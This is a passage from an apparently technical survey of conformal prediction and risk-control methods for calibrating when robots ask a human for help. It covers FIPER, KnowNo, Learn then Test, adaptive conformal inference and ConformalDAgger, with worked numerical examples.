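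A threshold that changes over time can detect such cases. The designer divides the successful runs into two groups, averages the first group's scores at each step, and finds the largest distance from that average in each run of the second group. A conformal quantile of those distances gives the width of a band around the average. Suppose the average score is 0.01 at step 20 and 0.06 at step 100, and the width is 0.03. The thresholds are then 0.04 and 0.09, so a score of 0.05 triggers a request at step 20 but not at step 100. Because each run contributes only its largest distance, the limit on false alarms still applies to whole episodes. The band works less well if successful runs vary in speed, since a robot that starts grasping early will have a high score at a step where the threshold is low.

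### FIPER

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared several such thresholds for FIPER, a system that needs no recorded failures. They consider failures dangerous to produce and too varied to cover. FIPER combines two scores, and both require only one policy.

The first score measures how unfamiliar the observation is. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. The score is the size of the difference between their outputs, which is larger on unfamiliar observations.

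The second score measures how scattered the policy's actions are. The policy generates a batch of action sequences for the same observation. FIPER sorts the predicted positions at each future step into small cells and calculates the entropy, which is low if a few cells contain nearly all the positions. The entropy is 1 bit if 32 sequences divide equally between a cell to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, and 5 bits if each sequence lands in a different cell. The variance could be equally high in both cases, but only the second suggests that the policy is uncertain about which action to take.

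FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm when both totals exceed their thresholds. Using only the current step produced alarms in most successful runs. Adding up the scores from the start of the episode delayed the alarms, largely because this method detected failed runs by their greater length.

Requiring both scores to be high also preserves the guarantee. If each threshold limits false alarms to 10%, the combined rate can't exceed 10%, because a combined alarm occurs only when both scores are high. If the rule instead asked when either score was high, as ThriftyDAgger's does, the limit would be 20%.

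Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair under a table. They varied the size, shape or starting position of the objects to cause more failures. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with alarm time as a share of the maximum episode length.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Time of alarm | Guarantee on false alarms |
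|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from each run's highest score | 59% | 13% | 45% | Yes |
| Band around the average run | 72% | 16% | 47% | Yes |
| Separate limit for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% | No |

The last threshold caught the most failures and gave the earliest alarms, but it treats each step separately, so the chance of a false alarm grows over the episode. Römer and colleagues used it for their main results, in which FIPER's accuracy, calculated the same way as Reward-DAgger's, was 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. They chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its performance on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

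Even the two thresholds with a guarantee produced more false alarms than the targets allowed. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%. The average target was 5.5%, but the measured false alarm rates were 13% and 16%. There are at least three possible reasons. The guarantee covers successful runs under the original conditions, while many test runs used altered objects. They also trained the unfamiliarity score on the same runs they used for calibration, which they acknowledge the proof doesn't allow. Finally, they had only ten successful runs for each real task. The lowest false alarm rate that ten runs can guarantee is 1/11, or 9.1%, so only the 10% target was attainable. The band leaves fewer runs for the quantile, so the lowest rate it can guarantee is even higher.

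### Two detectors from 2026

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used the highest score per episode for a two-armed robot that a technician operated remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. Their detector predicts the next camera images from the recent past, and the score is its estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. They trained and calibrated it on successful runs only.

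With a target false alarm rate of 15%, the detector correctly classified 88% of successful runs and 95% of failed ones. The threshold came from seven successful runs, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/8, or 12.5%. Over 32 random choices of calibration runs, the share of successes classified correctly had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The strongest competing method caught 91% of the failures, but with only nine failed runs, the difference is less than half a run. Ward and colleagues concede that their method violates exchangeability. Reducing each run to one number removes the problem of correlated steps, but runs may still not be exchangeable because operators change and hardware wears out.

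In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) track the positions of objects in a scene and compare the objects' movements, and how those movements relate to each other, with expert demonstrations. This can reveal a misplaced cup even when the robot's motion looks normal. They use a band over time but omit the small-sample correction, so they describe the resulting level as approximate.

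They also report that the false alarm rate didn't match the chosen level. At a level of 5%, the detector flagged 0.2% to 3% of the steps in normal runs, and at 99% it flagged 10% to 15%. But the level refers to the share of whole runs with an alarm, so these figures don't show that calibration failed. A run with one flagged step out of 100 counts as a run with an alarm, even though only 1% of its steps are flagged. To check the calibration, a designer has to count the runs with at least one alarm.

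Their comparison of how closely each score's alarms matched real failures is more informative. They measured this with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing. After the same kind of calibration, the simpler of their two object-based scores reached 0.68 on one dataset and 0.64 on the other, while the best competing methods reached 0.22 and 0.33. Scores calibrated to limit false alarms can therefore differ greatly in how well they detect failures.

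### An average over calibration sets

The 9.8% chance of a miss is an average over all the sets of 50 failures the designer might have recorded. The threshold she gets from her particular set has its own true miss rate, which may be higher.

That rate exceeds 15% if the fifth-lowest recorded score lies above the 15th percentile of all possible failure scores. For this to happen, at most four of the 50 recorded failures can have come from the lowest 15%. If the failures are independent and have no tied scores, the chance is

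$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{50}{i}\,0.15^{\,i}\,0.85^{\,50-i}\approx 0.11$$

The same calculation for other numbers of failures, with the target still at 10%, gives the following results.

| Recorded failures | Place of the threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | lowest | 10.0% | 23% |
| 20 | 2nd-lowest | 9.5% | 18% |
| 50 | 5th-lowest | 9.8% | 11% |
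| 100 | 10th-lowest | 9.9% | 6% |
| 300 | 30th-lowest | 10.0% | under 1% |

All five designers can truthfully claim an average miss rate of at most 10%, but the first has much more reason to worry about her own robot. With 50 failures, there is a 43% chance that the true miss rate exceeds the 10% target. A designer who needs a limit on the miss rate of her particular threshold has to use a procedure whose limit holds with a stated confidence, which usually requires more failures or produces more requests for help.

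The driving experiments also show this variation. At a 10% target on the second collection of drives, the variance that Luo and colleagues report corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points across random splits of the data. Part of that comes from the limited number of test cases. They consider the variation small and take it as evidence that misses rarely cluster. But they used only one trajectory from each recorded scene and shuffled the data, so the experiment couldn't reveal misses that cluster in one place or on one day.

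### Different kinds of failure

A robot can also meet a limit on the overall miss rate while often missing one kind of failure. Suppose ten of the 50 recorded failures occurred in bottleneck states and have the lowest scores. With the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the robot has a 5/11, or 45%, chance of missing a new bottleneck failure, but it catches almost all the others, so the overall miss rate still meets the 10% target.

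The designer can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of state. This is Mondrian conformal prediction, which Luo and colleagues use in a simple form when they rank failures separately from successes. For the bottlenecks, she would use the lowest of the ten scores, giving a miss rate of 1/11, or 9.1%. For the other 40 failures, the fourth-lowest score gives 4/41, or 9.8%. The robot has to identify the kind of state it is in, so the categories should depend on things it can observe, such as the stage of the task. Each category also needs enough failures, and ten bottleneck failures can't support a miss-rate limit below 9.1%.

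Kinds of failure that are absent from the calibration set have no such protection. Feldman and colleagues tested this by changing which side of the room their quadcopter started from, and so which obstacles it was likely to hit. When all 25 recorded failures came from flights starting on one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started on the other. When a quarter of the recorded failures came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near the 5% target for every mix of starting sides they tested.

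People can also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Feldman and colleagues suggest calibrating on each person's stopped flights separately and checking whether one person's warning region covers the states where the other stopped the robot. If it doesn't, the system can warn whenever the state falls in either region. The limit then holds for both people, but there are more false alarms.

### Asking when several actions are plausible

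Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible answers instead of a disagreement threshold. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses such sets in a method called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps for a robot and gives each one a probability. The robot acts alone if the prediction set contains exactly one step and otherwise asks a person to choose.

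The size of the set depends on a calibration set of tasks with known correct answers. Suppose a designer has 50 such tasks and records the probability the model gave to the correct step in each. If the fifth-lowest of these probabilities is 0.15, the prediction set for a new task contains every step with a probability of at least 0.15. By the same rank argument, the chance that the set leaves out the correct step is at most 5/51.

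Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are in the set and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.06, only the plastic bowl is in the set and the robot picks it up without asking.

KnowNo's guarantee differs from a limit on the miss rate because it covers all tasks, including those the robot would have done correctly alone. If a robot fails in 5% of tasks without help, it can meet a 10% limit on errors over all tasks without ever asking, while a 10% limit on the miss rate allows missed failures in only 0.5% of tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person chooses correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. It doesn't limit the number of requests, and a poorly informed model will often produce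 large sets, which makes the robot ask often.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability that the model assigns to a correct step in the sequence. This corresponds to taking the highest disagreement score in an episode, and it makes the limit apply to the whole task. The method suits robots that choose among a few named actions. A gripper that can move any distance in any direction has no short list of options to put in a set, so its designer would first have to group the possible movements into a few distinct plans.

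## Risk-controlling procedures and limits on misses and requests together

A conformal threshold computed from 50 failures keeps the miss rate below 10% on average, but there is a 43% chance that a designer's particular threshold misses more than 10% of failures. She may want a limit that very probably holds for her threshold, or a limit on requests as well as misses. Three related procedures cover these cases. Each limits a risk, here meaning the average of some loss over future cases. If the loss is 1 for a missed failure and 0 for a caught one, the risk is the miss rate.

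*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) covers systems that output a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses for one scan. Enlarging the set makes a miss less likely, as lowering a robot's threshold does. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to losses with values between 0 and 1. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that the loss change in only one direction and allows several limits at once.

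| | Risk-controlling prediction sets | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | Expected loss | Expected loss | One or more expected losses |
| Guarantee | At a stated confidence | On average | At a stated confidence |
| Must the loss fall (or stay level) as the threshold falls? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assumption about the cases | Independent, from one distribution | Exchangeable | Independent, from one distribution |

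### Fifty failures under two kinds of limit

Conformal risk control chooses the highest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{sum of the recorded losses}+B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded cases, $B$ the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ the limit. Adding $B$ treats the new case as if it will turn out as badly as possible. With 50 failures, a limit of 10% and a largest loss of 1, the number of misses plus one can be at most 5.1, so the designer can accept four observed misses. The rank argument gives the same threshold.

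*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this limit is again an average over calibration sets. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a program that outlines polyps in gut images so that it would miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean miss rate was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

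Risk-controlling prediction sets work with an upper confidence limit on the risk at each threshold. The designer starts from the lowest threshold and raises it for as long as the upper limit stays below her target. For losses of 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial calculation. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of seeing one miss or none among 50 failures would be

$$0.9^{50}+50\times0.1\times0.9^{49}\approx0.034$$

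and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be 11.2%. At 95% confidence, the designer can therefore accept one observed miss but not two. The upper limit on the true miss rate is 9.1% after one miss and 12.1% after two.

If the true miss rate is 10%, the chance of seeing no misses among $n$ failures is $0.9^n$, which first drops below 5% at 29 failures. With fewer than 29 failures, the only way to certify a 10% limit with 95% confidence is to ask for help in every episode.

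| Recorded failures | Misses allowed on average | Misses allowed at 95% confidence | Average miss rate under the 95% rule | Requests per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2 | 0 | 3.3% | 648 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 3.9% | 620 |
| 100 | 9 | 4 | 5.0% | 579 |
| 300 | 29 | 21 | 7.3% | 504 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 84 | 8.5% | 473 |

The last column applies the average miss rates to the 1,000-episode example, where a threshold that missed exactly 10% of failures would lead to 438 requests. Compared with that threshold, 95% confidence requires about 180 extra requests with 50 recorded failures and about 35 with 1,000. Bates and colleagues suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for a limit of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. For a miss rate, those cases must be failures, so a robot that fails in 5% of episodes needs 20,000 episodes to record 1,000.

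The designer can try many thresholds on the same data without the usual correction, because raising the threshold can only increase the miss rate. The chosen threshold is too high only if the confidence limit is wrong at the one point where the true miss rate reaches 10%, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

The choice of confidence limit matters when failures are scarce. The simplest limit that Bates and colleagues describe, given only as an illustration, adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed miss rate, where $n$ is the number of failures and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With 50 failures and a $\delta$ of 5%, the margin is 17 percentage points. Certifying a miss rate of at most 10% this way would take at least 150 failures with no misses.

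Stating a confidence also requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability. If the 50 failures came from five shifts and those on the same shift were all alike, the binomial calculation would treat five pieces of evidence as 50.

### Weighting failures by severity

The loss can also reflect how serious a failure is. In an example with brain scans, Bates and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to overlooking a stroke and 0.1 to the least serious mistake. For a robot, the loss could be the minutes spent dealing with a missed failure, such as 60 for a broken part and 5 for a dropped block.

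Suppose the designer has 50 recorded failures and wants the average loss per failure to be at most 4 minutes. Conformal risk control requires the total loss from observed misses, plus the maximum loss from one failure (60 minutes), to be at most 4 × 51 = 204 minutes. The misses can therefore add up to 144 minutes. She sorts the failures by score and raises the threshold past them one at a time, stopping before the total loss would exceed 144 minutes. The resulting threshold might miss 28 dropped blocks, or two broken parts and four dropped blocks.

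Rare but very severe failures make such a limit hard to certify. If a failure could take up 1,000 minutes, the term for the new case alone would add almost 20 minutes to the average. A 4-minute limit would then need at least 249 recorded failures, even if none of them were that severe. Bates and colleagues also prove that if losses have no upper bound, no finite amount of data can give a useful confidence limit without further assumptions. The designer therefore has to set a maximum loss and handle anything worse by other means, such as a physical guard.

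When losses are weighted by severity, bounding them at a stated confidence level requires a different calculation from the binomial one. Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is tighter when the losses vary little.

Weighting changes the threshold, but the robot still asks in the episodes with the most disagreement, regardless of how severe failures there would be. For diagnoses, Bates and colleagues instead rank each possible answer by its expected loss and prove that this gives the smallest sets of answers on average if the probabilities are exact.

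### When more requests cause more failures

Asking for help can increase failures if the expert sometimes fails too. In the 1,000-episode example, 50 episodes fail if the robot never asks, and 70 fail if it always asks an expert who fails in 7% of takeovers. With the same expert and a threshold of 1.00, about 28 episodes fail, 15 without a request and 13 during a takeover.

The total falls and then rises as the threshold comes down, so neither of the first two procedures applies. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in *Conformal Risk Control* that the expected loss can then almost reach its maximum possible value, whatever limit the user chose. Their remedy replaces each case's loss at a given threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any lower one. An episode that the expert would spoil then counts as a failure at every threshold, so the estimated risk can never fall below about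 7%, although the true risk at a threshold of 1.00 is 2.8%.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with one that corrects the average loss instead of each case's loss. Correcting the average generally gives lower estimates, but here it would also stop at 7%, because that is the failure rate when the robot always asks. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof needs a one-directional loss only to establish that the procedure is stable, meaning roughly that its result depends little on any single case. Other losses can therefore have a guarantee if the procedure is stable for them. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which the adjustable number changes how an agent acts and the expected loss can move in either direction.

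### Testing each threshold separately

Learn then Test avoids the problem by testing each candidate threshold separately. For each one, it calculates a p-value, the chance of results at least as good as the observed ones if the threshold broke the limit. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold meets the limit.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to keep a bad threshold from passing by luck. It divides the accepted chance of error by the number of candidate thresholds. With six candidates and 95% confidence, a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 5%/6, or about 0.83%.

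Fixed-sequence testing often needs less data. The designer orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. For a limit on misses, she would start with the lowest threshold. In the 1,000-episode example, a threshold of −0.50 misses about one of the 50 failures, which gives a p-value of 3.4%, so it passes in the fixed sequence but would not with the Bonferroni correction. If several thresholds pass, she can use the same data to choose the one with the fewest requests, because the guarantee covers all of them together.

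The procedure also works for systems with several adjustable numbers. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes it for any number of thresholds, so it could cover ThriftyDAgger's four. Testing many combinations of settings requires more failures, though. To certify one of Reward-DAgger's 3,600 combinations for a 10% miss rate with the Bonferroni correction, a designer would need at least 107 failures without a miss, compared with 29 for a single combination chosen in advance. She can test fewer combinations by using one part of her recordings to find a promising few and another part to test them.

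### Two limits that conflict

Conformal risk control can handle several limits if lowering the threshold helps meet all of them. A designer with separate limits for broken parts and dropped blocks would calculate a threshold for each and use the lower one. She can't do this for misses and requests, because a lower threshold reduces misses but increases requests.

At each threshold, Learn then Test calculates one p-value per limit and keeps the larger. If a threshold really breaks a limit, the p-value for that limit is rarely small, so the larger of the two is rarely small. The designer therefore corrects for the number of thresholds but not the number of limits.

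Suppose she wants to miss at most 10% of failures and ask for help in at most 10% of episodes. She uses the 1,000 episodes as her calibration set, and the counts happen to match their expected values.

| Threshold | Failures missed out of 50 | p-value for misses | Requests | p-value for requests | Larger p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 35 | 1.00 | 37 | under 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1.42 | 23 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
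| 1.00 | 15 | 1.00 | 185 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 1.00 | 254 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.22 | 5 | 0.62 | 438 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.50 | 1 | 0.03 | 706 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No threshold passes, so the procedure returns nothing. This can also happen when there are too few recordings, but you can usually tell the reason from the observed rates. If some threshold had produced 4% misses and 8% requests, more data might have been enough to certify it. Here no threshold comes close to meeting both limits, so collecting more data would not help.

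She has four options, and she can combine them:

- Improve the score. The failures' mean score would have to be about 2.85 instead of 1.5. The grasping score that Luo and colleagues tested separated failures from successes well enough.
- Add staff. Operators would have to answer about 438 requests per 1,000 episodes instead of 100.
- Narrow the task. In the bottleneck example, where ten of the 50 failures score like successes, catching 45 takes 646 requests. If a fixture took over that stage and prevented those ten failures, about 433 requests would catch 90% of the other 40. That is a large reduction, but still far from 100.
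- Accept more misses. With 100 requests, the robot misses about 46% of its failures.

These figures describe what is possible, but certifying it is harder. With 50 failures among 1,000 episodes and one threshold chosen in advance, the designer can certify both limits at 95% confidence only after observing at most one miss and at most 84 requests. A robot would average one miss and 84 requests only if its failures had a mean score of about 3.8. With the present score, a threshold of about 1.53 leads to 84 requests and 26 misses. Those counts would certify a request rate of at most 10% and a miss rate of at most 65%, but not a miss rate of at most 60%.

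Two limits are easier to meet when the system has two thresholds. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a program that either rejects an image as unfamiliar or lists its possible labels. One threshold mainly determined how many images the program rejected, and the other how long its lists were. They limited wrongly rejected images to 5% and lists without the correct label to 1%, and calibrated on 8,000 images. They accepted a 10% chance of breaking a limit, and broke one in about 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A robot with a single disagreement threshold can't adjust its rates of misses and requests separately, because that threshold determines both.

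### Limiting errors and requests in robotics

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) uses Learn then Test to limit both a robot's errors and its requests for help. The robot predicts what a person wants and asks only if the likely possibilities lead to different actions. In one task, it sorts objects by a rule the person has in mind. If a carrot could belong with the vegetables or with the orange objects, the robot asks. If it can't tell whether the person calls a bin "vegetables" or "produce", it doesn't need to ask, because both names refer to the same bin.

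The user sets a separate limit for each risk, such as the probability of failure and the probability of a request. The procedure looks for combinations of a confidence threshold and model settings that meet all the limits. Lidard and colleagues report that, in simulated and real tasks, the robot needed 5% to 30% less help than with the comparison methods. Their guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration situations.

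Lidard and colleagues' limit on wrong actions, like KnowNo's, covers all situations, so a robot that rarely fails could meet both this limit and the limit on requests by never asking for help. A designer who wants to catch most failures has to apply the error limit only to situations where the robot would fail. She can use the same tests with a disagreement score, although Lidard and colleagues used predictions of what the person wants.

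KnowNo, the method in *Robots That Ask For Help*, can also guarantee a minimum rate of completed tasks at a stated confidence, but it does not guarantee a maximum rate of help requests.

### Labelling only a share of the cases

The procedures so far assume that every calibration case has a label. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) lets the designer label only a chosen share of cases as they arrive. The designer can also check the result after every label without weakening the guarantee.

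For each threshold, their method has the designer start with an imaginary capital of 1 and bet repeatedly that the miss rate is below the limit. With a limit of 10% and a bet of size $b$, each caught failure multiplies her capital by $1+0.1b$ and each missed one by $1-0.9b$. If the true miss rate is 10% or higher, her capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Once it reaches 20, she can use that threshold with 95% confidence, provided all lower thresholds have passed too.

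The largest allowed bet is $1/0.9$. With it, 29 caught failures in a row are enough, as in the binomial calculation, but a single miss permanently reduces the capital to zero. With a bet of 0.5, she needs 62 caught failures with no misses, or 74 with one.

To save labels, the method decides at random whether to label each case and weights the labelled ones as in a random audit. The probability of labelling can differ between cases as long as the expected share of labelled cases stays within the budget, and it should be highest where the loss is hardest to predict.

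The miss rate is calculated only over failures, and nobody knows which episodes are failures before labelling them. The designer can get around this by giving a missed failure a loss of 1, a caught failure a loss of 0 and a success a loss of 0.1. The average loss over all episodes is then at most 0.1 exactly when the miss rate is at most 10%. The loss for a missed failure differs from the loss for a success by 0.9, while the loss for a caught failure differs by only 0.1. If she knew only whether the robot had asked for help, then at a threshold of 0.22 the formula that Xu and colleagues derive would have her review episodes without a request nearly three times as often as those with one. With a budget of 300 reviews per 1,000 episodes, she would review about 234 of the 562 episodes without a request and 66 of the 438 with one.

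Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with labels limited to 30% of cases. For the same number of labels, choosing which cases to label by their predicted uncertainty led to settings closer to the best safe one than labelling every case or a random 30% did. The share of trials with an unsafe setting stayed below the accepted 5%.

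With a smaller labelling budget, the designer still has to wait longer to collect enough labelled failures. If she labels a random 30% of episodes, she needs about 97 failures to get 29 labelled ones, which takes roughly 1,930 episodes if 5% fail. When a human has taken over during an episode, the labeller must judge whether the robot would have failed alone, and the method doesn't correct for wrong judgements.

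## Updating the threshold when the policy, the expert or the surroundings change

Every method so far assumes that new cases resemble the recorded ones. When a robot learns from its takeovers, this assumption fails even if nothing else changes, because each round of training produces a new ensemble with new scores. Changes in the surroundings, operators, hardware or sensors can also break it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that robots in long deployments need adaptive calibration or regular refitting.

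### What breaks a calibrated threshold

Retraining can change the scores even for the same observations. A designer can check for this before releasing a new policy by running the old and new ensembles on the same recorded observations, which doesn't require labels.

New objects or sensors change the scores of new cases but not those of old recordings. Ward and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They recoloured the blue block orange or green, and halved or removed its friction. The scores were generally higher than normal after all four changes. Their score is the uncertainty of a model that predicts camera images, so an ensemble of policies may react differently.

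If the expert changes habits, the disagreement score may not change, because the ensemble members all learned from the old demonstrations and still agree on the old way of doing the task. To detect the change, the designer can look for states where disagreement is low but the expert's action differs from the robot's proposal. Takeovers will also get longer if the robot regains control only when the two actions match.

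Human help can leave the robot in states it never reached during calibration runs without help. This may be the reason if the robot makes many requests soon after it regains control, although a hand-back threshold that is too loose also causes repeated requests.

The 1,000-episode example shows how such changes appear in the logs. The threshold stays at 1.42 in every row.

| Change | Requests | Share of requests wasted | Failures without a request |
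|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 73% | 23 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 206 | 83% | 14 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 43 | 61% | 33 |
| Failures double, with the usual scores | 123 | 57% | 47 |
| 50 extra failures that score like successes | 100 | 70% | 70 |

The last row could describe an expert who now wants the parts in a different bin. Missed failures triple while the number of requests stays the same, so a designer who watched only the requests would not notice the increase. In the second row, the robot misses fewer failures than before, although the change looks alarming to the operators.

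### Adjusting the threshold after each error

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts a conformal threshold as results come in. The method was designed for prediction intervals, which widen after an error and narrow after a correct prediction. For a robot that must limit its miss rate, the same rule lowers the threshold after a missed failure and raises it slightly after a caught one.

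The designer keeps her recorded failure scores but changes the quantile she takes from them. With a target miss rate of $\alpha$ and a step size of $\gamma$, the quantile level $a$ changes after each failure as follows:

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 for a missed failure and 0 for a caught one. Suppose she has 50 recorded failures, a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05. The level starts at 10%, which puts the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. One missed failure reduces the level to 5.5%, so the threshold drops to the second-lowest score. In the 1,000-episode example, that would typically increase requests from about 440 to about 620. Each caught failure then raises the level by half a percentage point, so nine catches cancel out one miss.

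A larger step makes the threshold adapt faster but also makes it less stable. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 and tested the method on stock prices, predicting how much each would fluctuate the next day. A fixed 10% level sometimes failed badly, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, the error rate over any two-year period stayed about as close to 10% as it would have if the errors were random. Gibbs and Candès show results for four stocks, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive level performed well on all 12 they examined.

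The method guarantees that over $T$ cases

$$\left|\text{average error rate}-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(a_1,1-a_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This holds for any sequence of cases, even if they are not exchangeable, which is why *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the method for safety analysis with learned models of a robot's surroundings. But the guarantee becomes useful only after many failures. With a step of 0.05, the right-hand side is $19/T$, so the miss rate is guaranteed to be within five percentage points of the target only after 380 failures. If 5% of episodes fail, that takes about 7,600 episodes. With a step of 0.005, it takes 3,620 failures.

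The guarantee is also less demanding than it sounds, because the average would reach the target even if the scores were random numbers. If the level falls below zero, the robot asks for help in every episode and can't miss a failure, so the level rises again. If the level goes above one, the robot never asks and misses every failure, so the level falls. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* that the bound can hold even if the system often gives intervals that include everything or nothing.

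The step size is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how quickly conditions will change. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022), presents a method that adapts to the size of the change and bounds the error over shorter periods.

### When labels arrive only sometimes

A stock's next price is always published, but a robot rarely learns what the expert would have done. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) introduce intermittent quantile tracking for this situation. It adjusts a limit $q$ directly instead of choosing a quantile from a list of scores:

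$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\frac{\gamma}{p_t}(e_t-\alpha)\quad\text{if feedback arrives}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of feedback at step $t$. In this application, $q$ is the limit on the distance between the expert's action and the robot's, and an error means that the distance exceeded $q$. The limit therefore rises after an error. Without feedback, it does not change.

Suppose the target is 0.1, the step size is 0.05 and the chance of feedback, $p_t$, is 0.25. Dividing the step size by $p_t$ gives 0.2, so when feedback arrives, the limit rises by $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ after an error and falls by $0.2\times0.1=0.02$ otherwise. If 12 of 40 steps are errors, feedback on every step, without the division, would raise the limit by $12\times0.045-28\times0.005=0.40$. With the division, feedback on only ten of those steps, three of them errors, raises it by the same amount, $3\times0.18-7\times0.02=0.40$.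 On average, dividing by $p_t$ makes up for the missing labels.

If the chance of feedback is constant, dividing by it is the same as using a larger step. Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on Amazon's stock price, revealing the true price 10% of the time and aiming for intervals that contained it 90% of the time. With their smallest step setting, the intervals contained 87.6% of prices with the division and 69.0% without it. A step ten times as large also gave 87.6% without the division. The division is therefore mainly useful when the chance of feedback varies. Large steps can also make the intervals much wider. With the division, the largest setting's intervals contained 93.7% of prices but were about nine times as wide as the middle setting's, which contained 90.3%.

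The designer has to know the chance of feedback, and that chance must not depend on whether the robot is wrong. Operators who step in when they see trouble break this condition. Suppose they give feedback on half of the errors and only a tenth of the other steps, while the rule uses a constant 25%. The limit then settles where about 2% of steps are errors instead of 10%, so the intervals are too wide and the robot asks too often. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem on their real robot by having the interface prompt for feedback at random 20% of the time.

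The guarantee again concerns the long-run average. For a constant step and chance of feedback, the error rate differs from the target by at most $(B+\gamma/p)/(\gamma T)$, where $B$ is the largest possible distance between the two actions. If $B$ is 1, the bound in the example above is $24/T$, or 24 percentage points after 100 steps. The proof averages over whether feedback arrives, so a single run can miss the target by more than this. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) accordingly describes a closely related rule as controlling the expected error rate.

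*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) extends the idea by adding prior knowledge while keeping the long-run guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lists other methods that need only an occasional report of whether the prediction was wrong. Such methods would suit an operator who can say that the robot's plan was bad but has no time to demonstrate a better one.

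### ConformalDAgger and experts who change their minds

ConformalDAgger, an imitation learning method from Zhao and colleagues, uses intermittent quantile tracking. The robot draws an interval around each action it proposes and asks for help when the interval is too wide. If the expert starts acting differently, the first few corrections fall outside the interval. This widens the interval, so the robot asks for more help within the same episode.

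Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot carrying a cup to a goal chosen by a software expert. The robot began with ten demonstrations and retrained after each of 15 rounds of deployment. The expert also gave feedback on a random 20% of steps. The researchers compared ConformalDAgger with EnsembleDAgger, LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger in four situations, using five runs each.

When the expert suddenly switched to a new goal, ConformalDAgger increased the share of steps with expert input from about 20% to about 60%, while EnsembleDAgger's share stayed near 30%. At the switch, 40% of the expert's actions fell outside ConformalDAgger's intervals. All of them fell outside EnsembleDAgger's intervals, which extended three standard deviations from the ensemble's average. The share of actions outside the intervals later settled at about 20% for ConformalDAgger and 40% for EnsembleDAgger. LazyDAgger asked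 for more help than ConformalDAgger, and SafeDAgger asked for less.

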